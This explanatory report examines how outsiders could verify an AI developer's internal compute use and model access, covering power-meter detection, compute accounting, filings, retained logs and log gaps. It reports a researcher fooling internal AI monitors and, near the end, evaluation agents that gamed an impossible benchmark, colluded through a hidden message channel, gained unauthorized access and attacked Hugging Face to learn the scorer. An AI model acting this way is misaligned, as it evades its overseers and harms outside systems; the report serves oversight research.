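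Suppose a company runs 10,000 inference jobs a day, along with ten hidden training jobs. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of the inference jobs raises 300 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten training jobs, only 10 of its 310 alarms are real, or about 3%. At 20 minutes each, checking the alarms would take more than 100 hours of work a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

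This example treats 3% as the rate for a whole job, but Rahman and Tajdari measured it for each 30-second window. A one-hour job has 120 windows. If errors occurred independently and a single flagged window triggered an alarm, about 98% of innocent one-hour jobs would set one off. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain kinds of job. A verifier could raise an alarm only when most of a job's windows look like training. This would prevent false alarms from occasional errors, but not from innocent jobs that look like training throughout.

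Training is easier to detect when the run is long. At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, the simulated facility meter would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. By combining the windows, Kimpson and colleagues got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A frontier training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can wait for a day's evidence, but the short training run in the overnight job described earlier might finish within minutes.

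A verifier could also use the operator's job list to narrow the search. If a rule covers only training on more than 1,000 chips, the verifier can skip a job that used eight, provided it can confirm the chip count. This would help little with a cap on all research computing, because thousands of small experiments may add up to a large total.

### How far the results apply to real data centers

None of the four studies measured a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used no more than eight chips in one server, and the models they trained had at most 70 billion weights. They also assumed that nobody could tamper with the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, and their inference recordings covered only prompt reading, not token generation. None of the studies tested Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, although Anthropic rents computing from both companies.

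Kimpson and colleagues simulate a setting closer to a large data center than the other studies do, but their data are synthetic. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements and assumes that power dips by about 30% between computing phases. *EasyRider* reports dips of 80%, so real training might be easier to detect. They built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the meter would raise more false alarms. In the simulation, the tracker detected undeclared training that used as little as a fifth of the AI workload's power, but they did not test smaller shares.

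Meta's experience confirms that the power swings occur at this scale and can disappear for ordinary reasons. Operators want to smooth large, rapid swings because they can destabilize the grid and damage equipment. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's smoothing software completely removed the training-related pulses from a very large cluster's power draw and slowed the work by less than 3%. The much higher overhead of disguising training would not deter a developer that already had such software to protect the grid.

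Some operators may smooth the load with batteries or similar equipment instead. A verifier could put the meter between that equipment and the chips, where the swings are still visible. Moving the meter would not help with Meta's software, which changes the power draw of the chips themselves. A rule that relied on power readings would need to address smoothing, perhaps by requiring the operator to declare it and supply other evidence, such as network traffic between the chips.

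### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which the studies treat as separate activities. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then tries again. Generating these attempts, known as rollouts, is the same kind of computation as answering a user.

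Rollouts often take up most of the time in a reinforcement learning step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70% to over 90% of each step. In the paper's own smaller test, they took 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer reasoning. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning the open model Olmo 3 32B into a reasoning model took 17 times as much data-center energy as turning it into an ordinary instruction-following model, mostly because of rollouts.

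Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for reinforcement learning, and the chips spend 80% of their time producing rollouts. That is 192,000 of the cluster's 240,000 chip-hours a day. Producing rollouts means running a model to generate output, so a perfectly accurate detector would classify those hours as inference. A cap on training compute that relied on the detector would therefore leave out four-fifths of the compute used for training.

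Rollouts differ from ordinary inference in some ways that a verifier might notice. Gholipour and colleagues explain that the training system sends out a whole batch of tasks at once, while users' requests arrive at different times. In the simplest arrangement, chips generating short answers finish early and wait for those generating the longest ones. The system sends new weights to the servers after each update. Chip counters across the cluster could reveal many chips waiting at once, and a network tap between the servers could reveal the weight transfers. But a step with long answers can take minutes, so this pattern may repeat far more slowly than the once-a-second cycle that Kimpson and colleagues looked for.

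Developers are also removing some of these differences to save time and money. Many newer systems produce rollouts on some chips while other chips update the weights, so fewer chips sit idle. One system in the survey, ROSE, uses idle chips from the servers that answer users. The same chip may then switch between serving users and helping to train a model within minutes, and its power draw would be a poor guide to which it was doing.

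*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. *Beyond Training* says governance focused on training because "training compute was where capability was made". Much of the computing that now improves a model is inference done during reinforcement learning, which weakens the case for treating inference as a separate, less important category. A cap on research computing could avoid the problem by counting all the chip-hours in a reinforcement learning run. The verifier would then need to know which inference jobs belonged to the run, and the most direct evidence is the developer's own job records.

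Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell when a 14-day wait starts. It usually follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A cloud provider might see the once-a-second rhythm stop at the end of pre-training, while the weights kept changing for weeks. If the provider assumed training had ended, the 14 days could run out before the model was finished. A dated series of the model identifiers described earlier would show when the weights last changed, but the developer would have to supply it.

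## Can compute data reveal undeclared internal inference?

Requests from customers and from the developer's engineers run on the same weights and chips, sometimes in the same batch, so a power meter cannot distinguish between them. A perfect training detector would correctly classify both as inference. Kimpson's method of comparing activity with declared work would not flag the undeclared requests either, because they involve the same kind of computation as the declared ones.

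A developer could hide internal inference by leaving jobs out of its report to a verifier or by labeling them as customer traffic. Omitted jobs use chip time and electricity beyond what the reported jobs account for, but mislabeled jobs leave no such gap. To detect mislabeling, the verifier has to check whether customers really used as much compute as the developer reported.

### Matching chip-hours to declared work

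Compute accounting is a way to look for omitted jobs. Scher and Thiergart describe it as a method for showing that a data center has not carried out a large training run. Applied to a developer's whole cluster, it has five steps:

1. The verifier counts the chips and multiplies by the hours in the period.
2. The developer supplies a registry of what the chips did.
3. The verifier checks a sample of the entries, for example by re-running jobs in a facility that both sides trust.
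4. The verifier converts the confirmed work into chip-hours and subtracts it from the total.
5. If too few chip-hours remain for a violation, the developer passes.

The last step suits a rule against large training runs, which need many chip-hours, but internal inference has no minimum size. Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because the verifier has to know about all of it.

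Consider a developer with 100,000 chips and a 720-hour month, or 72 million chip-hours. It might declare the following:

| Declared use | Share | Chip-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 45% | 32.4 million | Token counts |
| Training and experiments | 35% | 25.2 million | Job scheduler |
| Internal inference | 10% | 7.2 million | Token counts |
| Idle time and repairs | 10% | 7.2 million | Chip readings |

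The scheduler records chip-hours for training directly. For inference, a standing block of chips may serve both customers and staff, so somebody has to convert each group's tokens into chip-hours. The conversion is inexact because a server can often generate text for 30 people in little more time than for ten, so each token takes more chip time when traffic is light. Stored results also distort the token count, as in the overnight job.

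If the conversion overstates customer inference by 10% of the declared amount, 3.24 million chip-hours are available for something else, equivalent to 4,500 chips running all month. The developer's actual internal inference could then be 10.44 million chip-hours, 45% more than it declared.

These chips would fill about 560 eight-chip servers. If each server ran 30 agents at once, the developer could have nearly 17,000 agents working around the clock and finish about a million 12-hour jobs in the month. Used for training instead, the same chips would supply about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilization. That is less than 5% of a 10²⁶-operation training run. An error that is tolerable when checking for a frontier training run could therefore hide about a million 12-hour agent jobs.

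The same error could also make an honest company look guilty. A verifier could reduce it by measuring how many tokens the servers produce under realistic traffic, but even a 1% error could hide 450 chips, enough for about 100,000 of those jobs a month. If the verifier has only a monthly total, the developer could also use all 3.24 million hidden chip-hours during a 14-day wait, enough to run about 9,600 chips throughout it.

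### How much computing a power meter could miss

A power meter could provide a separate check on the total amount of computing. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to rule out. They assumed that another method had confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared number format.

The calculation starts from the fact that the energy needed for one operation varies. On the A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors and so uses less energy. The worst case arises when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity:

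1. The chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the declared work averages about 131 trillion. At the energy costs above, it could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts.
2. The verifier has to accept 287 watts as honest. A developer that gets the work done for 144 watts has 143 watts to spare.
3. The chip's overhead, such as the power it draws when idle, is uncertain by another 41 watts. This brings the spare power to 184 watts.
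4. The cheapest hidden operation, an 8-bit multiplication of zeros, costs 0.51 picojoules. With 184 watts, the developer can do about 361 trillion of these a second.
5. The hidden work also has to fit in the chip's free time. The declared work leaves 58% of the time free, and the chip can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so there is room for about 362 trillion.

Apart from rounding, the energy and time limits are the same at this point. Less declared work would leave the developer with less spare energy, and more would leave it with less free time. The ratio of 361 trillion to the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

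The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that real schedules may never reach, because it assumes the best case for the cheater in every respect. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built a working example. In the honest run, an A100 did its declared work on numbers that take a lot of energy to process, then sat idle for the rest of a 10-second window. In the cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy and added hidden 8-bit work. The cheating run passed the energy test with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

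This proves that a developer can hide work from the meter, but the hidden work used artificially little energy, about 0.54 picojoules per operation. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a small language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.5 picojoules. Using the real model's energy per operation in the formula, with no other help for the verifier, gives a limit of about 0.40, so a developer might be able to hide useful work equal to two-fifths of a chip's capacity.

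The limit falls much further as the verifier learns more:

| What the verifier can establish, cumulatively | Largest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations cost at least as much as those measured in the real model | 0.071 |
| That the chip was never in its lowest-power idle state | 0.059 |

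Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the developer's chip ran at, since speed and voltage affect how much energy the work uses. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1. No reliable method of observing the clock from outside is ready to deploy, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the developer's. With chips from different manufacturers, it could be about 0.54.

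Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and have no version of the formula for a whole data center, where the developer could choose how to spread work among thousands of chips. If the most favorable result carried over to 100,000 chips, the meter could still miss work equal to that of 5,900 chips running at full speed, which is more than the 4,500 chips in the token-counting example. Even a meter that left no room for hidden work would miss internal inference labeled as customer traffic, because the formula takes the declared work as given.

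### Checking what customers used

Customers have their own records of how much they used a model. *Beyond Training* reports that the AI services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all send the caller token counts with each request. Anthropic separately lists tokens read from stored results and tokens used for reasoning, which would make the conversion to chip-hours more accurate. If the developer overstated a customer's use, the customer's records could reveal it, but there are no such outside records for staff requests.

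A verifier could check a developer's token totals by contacting only some of its customers. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile, five customers supplied about 25% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year accounted for 74% of that year's revenue. Because this group is large, a verifier could ask a random sample of it for monthly token totals and compare these with the developer's figures.

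Payments are less precise evidence. At list prices, a $1 million bill could cover 20 billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5.1 or 50 billion from Opus 5.5. Discounts make the conversion even less certain. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue over the nine months, and a subscriber's monthly fee is weak evidence of how much that person used the model.

Internal inference would be easiest to hide by reporting it as use by free users, because they make no payments that a verifier could check against the reported usage. A network tap could help by counting the replies that leave the data center. The verifier would still need to know where those replies went, because the developer's own agents could be receiving them in another building.

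### Separate clusters and signed receipts

If a developer served its customers and its staff from separate clusters, the verifier could calculate an upper limit on internal inference in the staff cluster without counting tokens. The limit would be the number of chips in that cluster multiplied by the hours in the month. The verifier would still have to check that staff were not using the customer cluster. Separation could also be expensive, because the developer could not give customer chips to researchers when customer demand was low.

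A developer has no reason to put an unreleased model on a customer cluster. Scher and Thiergart suggest one promising approach, which is to use strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitor that site closely. They also suggest limiting the connections between small groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that enough data can pass for text inference but not for efficient large-scale training. Such limits could keep a customer cluster out of a large training run, but staff could still use it to run a finished model.

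Hardware-signed receipts would reduce the need to trust the developer's labels. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor signs statements about the chip's work with a secret key, which the device wipes if anyone tampers with the enclosure. Processors on different chips can combine their statements, for example to prove that a job stayed below a limit without revealing its exact size.

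To expose undeclared inference, the receipts would have to cover all of a chip's time. If a chip had receipts for 500 hours of work in a 720-hour month, the verifier could ask about the other 220. The receipts would also have to identify the user. If customers signed requests with their own keys, the developer could not attribute a staff request to an existing customer, but it could still open an account under another company's name.

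Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. *Beyond Training*, by contrast, puts hardware certificates for individual outputs in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research, while proof that inference ran inside a protected part of a processor may take only two or three.

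Software can provide narrower evidence. According to Sacra, Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve in November 2026 that can prove an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Anthropic has no plans to deploy the prototype, and the prototype would not reveal outputs for which the company supplied no proof.

### What Anthropic's securities filings show

Publicly traded companies have to report their costs, and they usually separate the cost of serving customers from research spending. This gives a developer a reason not to record internal inference as a cost of serving customers, because doing so would make its customers appear less profitable. It could give investors one figure and a verifier another, but either of them could then discover the difference.

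On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before its first public sale of shares. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses totaled $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, while computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion.

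The $9.7 billion research figure exceeds the reported total of $8.945 billion, so both cannot be right as described. The total appears sound, because subtracting the third-quarter expense from Sacra's nine-month figure gives the same amount. The $9.7 billion may include other research costs, such as salaries. The $2.4 billion is consistent with revenue of $16.286 billion and the 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

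If the whole $2.4 billion was for computing, serving customers accounted for about 27% of computing expense. The other $6.5 billion would include training and experiments, and probably much of the staff's own use of Claude. None of the reported totals separates internal inference from training, so they cannot show how much Anthropic's employees used its models.

An accountant also has to decide how to categorize the cost of internal use. The overnight job described earlier would probably count as research, but the cost might count as customer service if a support employee used the same model, or as administration if a company lawyer used it. When customers and staff share a cluster, the company needs a method for dividing its cost between them, and that method may depend on the same token counts the verifier is trying to check. An evaluator should therefore ask to see the method as well as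 the resulting split.

Spending is also a poor measure of chip-hours. Anthropic's computing expense in the third quarter was $9.863 billion, more than in the previous six months combined. Sacra reports that $5 billion of this was for short-term computing at higher prices. An outsider who assumed a constant price would overestimate the increase in chip-hours.

Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A company usually spreads the cost of chips it owns over several years, so the expense would not show how much the company used the chips. The same is true of the bill for a long cloud reservation.

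The filing is still useful because it gives a verifier a total to compare with the developer's other statements, and the company can face legal action if it misleads investors. However, according to the filing's cover, the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy or adequacy. Someone would also have to reconcile its dollar figures with the chip-hours.

### Which rules the data could test

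Compute data are most useful for enforcing a cap on research computing. In the worked example, the developer declares 32.4 million chip-hours of training, experiments and internal inference. It would appear to comply with a cap of 35 million, but because of the 10% error in customer inference, the real total could be 35.64 million. The verifier would therefore need a more accurate conversion, or the developer would have to stay further below the cap.

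A regulator could also count all chip time as research unless the developer proved that customers had used it or that the chips were idle. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving a job off the registry. It could still exaggerate its customers' use, but the regulator could check that claim against the customers' own records.

Compliance with a ban on using a particular model internally is much harder to check. One eight-chip server running all month uses 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.008% of the cluster's total, which is far too little to stand out in the accounts.

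Even perfect accounts of chip-hours would not be enough to verify a 14-day wait before internal use of a new model. Staff could keep using older models during the wait, so if some of them switched to the new one, total internal inference might not change. Only the developer's request log would show the switch.

Compute data could at least limit the scale of a breach if the developer kept the new model on a separate evaluation cluster. A cluster of 64 eight-chip servers could supply no more than about 172,000 chip-hours in 14 days. If the declared safety tests accounted for 150,000 of them, the verifier could ask about the remaining 22,000. Those remaining chip-hours would still be enough to run eight servers for the full 14 days.

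## Is metadata enough, or must prompts and outputs be kept?

The 22,000 unexplained chip-hours on the evaluation cluster could be extra safety tests or a breach of the 14-day wait. A metadata log would show which accounts used them and when. That is enough to check compliance with some rules, but others require someone to read what the staff and the agents wrote.

### One session in two logs

Suppose that on March 9, eight days into the wait, an engineer with an evaluation account opens a session with the new model and picks "safety testing" from the menu. The company keeps both kinds of log.

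| Time | Metadata log | Content log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | 41,000 tokens in, 1,200 out | The engineer asks the model to hide a bug in a copy of the company's data loader, to test whether a monitor catches it |
| 14:09 | 43,000 in, 900 out | The engineer asks how the bug works. The model explains, and mentions that the loader reads every file twice |
| 14:15 | 44,000 in, 2,600 out | The engineer asks for a version that reads each file once, and the model writes it |
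| 14:31 | 47,000 in, 300 out | The engineer asks for a short summary of the test |

A verifier could learn from the metadata log that one account sent the new model four requests in half an hour, using a total of 180,000 tokens. Each row would prove a breach of a flat ban. But Anthropic's promise allows safety tests, and only the request at 14:15 looks like research on better models. Its output is the longest, but many safety tests also produce long outputs.

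Only the code repository would show whether the company ever used the faster loader.

Investigators ask for text for similar reasons. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, sent a follow-up letter requesting the task prompts the models had received and asking what their reasoning traces showed. A list of accounts and times would not have provided this information.

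### How much metadata reveals

Metadata can sometimes reveal what a conversation was about. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested this on phone records in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016). According to the online magazine Inverse, they used an app to collect records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from 823 volunteers. Price (2016), in *New Research from Stanford Computer Scientists*, gives two examples of what they could infer. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, so probably had an irregular heartbeat. Another often called a gun dealer and a rifle manufacturer's support line, so probably owned a semiautomatic rifle.

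In both cases, the clue was who received the call. A log of requests to an AI model is more like a phone bill on which every call goes to the same number. An agent's tool log is closer to the volunteers' records, because it lists the repositories, data stores and test programs the agent contacted. If the agent in the example had saved the new loader to the training repository at 14:20, the verifier could have guessed the purpose without reading any prompts or outputs.

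The Stanford researchers also found it trivial to work out whose phone records they had. So a developer would give its engineers little privacy by replacing their names with numbers before showing a log to outsiders.

Network traffic can reveal more than an ordinary log does. Chat services send an answer a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on these patterns to pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering. They put 100 differently worded questions on that topic to 28 models, 100 times each, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions.

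For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering) with recall (the share of money laundering conversations that were flagged). Google's Gemini models scored 82–84% and Amazon's Nova models 71–78%, perhaps because Google and Amazon send more tokens in each packet. McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the classifiers would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected no false alarms when the classifier was set to find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations.

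That projection is uncertain, because a classifier that made no mistakes on 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms, compared with an average of at most 0.2 correct alarms.

Using this method to check a 14-day wait would be harder still. A metadata log normally keeps token totals, not packet patterns, so the verifier would need a network tap. The fixed release schedule of Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would also remove the timing clues. And the verifier would have to distinguish a test of a data loader from an improvement to the same loader, which is harder than telling questions about money laundering from questions about rainbows or coding courses.

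### Summaries in place of transcripts

A developer could let outsiders see summaries of the text. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to study customers' conversations this way. An AI model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. Analysts look at the groups instead of the conversations. On a synthetic dataset, Clio reproduced the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, it produced no groups containing private data.

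Outsiders can also use the tool to answer their own questions. In spring 2026, three external research institutions designed and ran studies with it, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. Evaluators could similarly ask what share of a new model's internal sessions involved training code, without needing to see the code.

Summaries of this kind are a poor way to find a rare breach. If five of 5,000 sessions broke the rule, they would make up 0.1%, and an error of a few percentage points in the mix of topics could easily hide them. Clio also leaves out very small groups to protect privacy, so it might omit these five sessions altogether. A separate summary for each session would be more useful to a verifier. But the 94% figure applies to the overall mix of topics, so it doesn't measure how often a summary of the March 9 session would omit the request at 14:15.

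### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

AI companies and their business customers have already fought over whether to keep prompts and outputs. Some customers had zero data retention, but on June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. The first two Mythos-class models were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards.

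Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, or divide an operation among several accounts. A developer that checked each request separately and then discarded it would miss the pattern.

Many customers objected to the rule. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies who said they had an "almost allergic reaction" to it. Some executives feared that their trade secrets would reach competitors, or that the AI companies would use what they learned to build rival products. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Banks, hospitals and law firms had a more practical concern. Rules often restrict who may see their records, and they need more notices and contracts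 for each new company that stores the data. Anthropic had warned in an August risk report that the requirement would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, OpenAI instead promised to keep zero retention and previewed a system, Private Safety Processing. It agreed with Anthropic that checking single requests was no longer enough. An OpenAI manager told Axios that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Under the new system, the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Software looks for patterns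 across conversations. The customer receives any alert in full, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity.

Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September after consulting more than 100 customers, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. The system opened to eligible customers as a public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that customers keep the prompts and outputs in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans them. When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team to investigate. The case contains no prompts or responses, and no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. For other customers, retention for at least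 30 days remains the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, had objected to the plan in August, arguing that where a copy is stored is a separate question from whether it exists. This is a fair complaint about the phrase "zero data retention", which now covers cases where a complete copy sits in the customer's cloud. It is also hard to judge how well either system works, because neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement includes figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

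By the autumn, both companies wanted software to read stored text, and the remaining argument was over who should store it. Keeping metadata had never been in dispute. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content. Anthropic already had such data when it decided to risk losing customers over the text, which suggests it did not think metadata was enough.

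### What carries over to internal use

Customer confidentiality, the strongest objection in that dispute, mostly does not apply when a developer's staff use its own model. It does apply when employees put customers' data into a prompt, for example to investigate a complaint. The objections about staff privacy, trade secrets and storage costs also still apply.

Storing prompts and outputs is cheap. The overnight job described earlier has about half a megabyte of distinct text, though a wasteful log that saved the whole input in each of the 600 rounds would need about 144 megabytes. If the company ran 10,000 such jobs a day, these logs would fill roughly 525 terabytes a year, or less than €10,000 worth of hard drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues used. Backups and a searchable index might multiply the cost several times without making it a serious expense for a frontier developer.

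Anthropic already uses software to check much of this text. After the July incidents, it extended its offline monitoring, which reviews sessions after the fact, to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic must therefore keep the text at least until the monitor has processed it. Keeping it longer would mainly increase the risk of misuse or theft.

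The arrangements for business customers suggest a way to limit that risk. Like the bank that does not want anyone else to hold its records, a developer being checked by outsiders could keep the text in its own storage and let an evaluator's software read it there, so that only alerts left its systems. But Anthropic's version sends the alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. That suits a bank that wants to investigate a thief using its account, but a developer would have a reason to ignore an alert about its own broken promise. OpenAI's version is a better model, because someone outside the organization at least learns that there was an alert and how serious it was.

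### Metadata for everything, text for some things

A developer does not have to treat all internal use alike. Three schemes are worth comparing.

| Scheme | Text the developer stores | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | None | Flat bans and caps on computing | The purpose is only a label |
| Content logs for high-risk use | Sessions with the newest model, or those a classifier flags | Waiting periods | Related work outside those sessions |
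| Sealed content logs | All of it, locked until an investigation | Incidents nobody predicted | Choosing which sessions to open |

If a company keeps content only for high-risk use, it needs a way to decide which sessions are high-risk. A session's stated purpose is a poor basis for that decision, because the verifier is trying to check whether it is true. A classifier can help with familiar dangers. Under Safety Retention, one of OpenAI's arrangements for customers, OpenAI can store and review text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. But a classifier for dangerous biology would not flag work on a faster data loader, and a classifier for capabilities research would need a definition of such research that the company and the verifier both accept.

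Choosing by model is simpler. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to its strongest models wherever customers use them, and Amazon's cloud service enforces it automatically by blocking requests to Fable 5 unless the customer has turned on data sharing (AWS, *Data retention*). A developer could configure its own servers to refuse any internal request to a new model unless content logging was on. In the earlier example of a 14-day wait, staff and agents used the new model in 6,000 runs. If each run was as long as the overnight job, the distinct text would total only 3 gigabytes.

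This would not cover a researcher who loaded the weights directly. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists several projects the company considered in February 2026, one of which was to test a system in which all use of its models, including research and training, would go through programming interfaces. The company chose two other projects in April. A misconfigured setting can also leave a gap in the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one flag, meant only for internal use, switched off logging as well as the bioweapon filters.

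Staff could also split the work between models. An engineer might ask the new model on March 9 which parts of the training code are slow, then have an older model rewrite them the next day. The content log would include the question but not the rewrite. The verifier would also need text from the older model to connect the two.

Sealed logs would include both. The developer would encrypt the text from all internal sessions and split the key with an evaluator, so that neither could read it alone. Investigators would decrypt only the sessions from the accounts and dates they needed. Anthropic's rules for customers' text already work somewhat like this. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can see it, using tools that prevent copying, and the company records each access. The same limits would help protect an engineer's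 private questions.

Verifiers may not know which sessions to open. Nothing in the metadata from March 9 would make them suspicious, so that session might stay sealed forever. They could open a random sample, or have software read every session while it stays sealed and report only the category and severity of what it finds. If the software wrongly flagged 3% of the 5,000 runs labeled "safety testing", the evaluators would have about 150 harmless sessions to open. At 20 minutes each, that would take 50 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to read all 5,000.

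A sealed log also has to be kept longer than the 30 days Anthropic chose for customers. In the earlier example of a 14-day wait for Mythos Preview, a 30-day limit would have left text from only about the last two days of the wait by the time Anthropic announced the model.

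## How logs have been falsified or left incomplete

A sealed log is useful only if it includes the sessions that matter and matches what happened in them. The developer may never have recorded a session. A person may have altered or deleted the record, as some employees of financial firms have done with business messages, or the AI system that the record describes may have altered it. Comparing two counts can reveal a missing record, but it may not reveal a falsified one, because falsifying a record may not change any count.

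### Safety checks that did not run

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that one of its safety classifiers had not run for about a year on a pipeline used by contractors. In this case, mentioned earlier, one setting switched off both logging and the bioweapon filters for 133 million conversations. Anthropic had kept conversations that it could check later.

A regulator who saw only the classifier's alerts would have found none from that pipeline and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. But if the classifier normally flagged one conversation in 100,000, the pipeline's 133 million conversations should have produced about 1,330 alerts, so zero would have been suspicious. The regulator could also compare the number of conversations the classifier examined with the number the pipeline handled. That comparison would need only metadata, but finding out what the contractors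 had asked would require the text. If Anthropic had kept text for only 30 days and found the problem at the end of the year, it could have checked the text from only about 8% of the period.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at the monitoring of internal AI agents more broadly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but the systems varied in quality, and an attacker could disable or fool them.

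A METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are roughly equivalent to a model's written reasoning. METR thinks monitors that read those notes would have caught the attack almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find such an attack very hard.

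METR's summary describes these weaknesses in general terms and doesn't give the share of internal agent activity that each company logged or reviewed. The companies could redact non-public information, and METR tried not to invite safety comparisons between them. To find the gaps, a regulator would have to ask each company how much agent activity it logs and how much of that anyone reviews, separately for customer products, staff tools and research experiments.

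A company may monitor its products more closely than its research. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face says that the company's production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was not running them on the agents involved, which were taking part in an internal evaluation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The evaluation used ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw.

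*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. These agents found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

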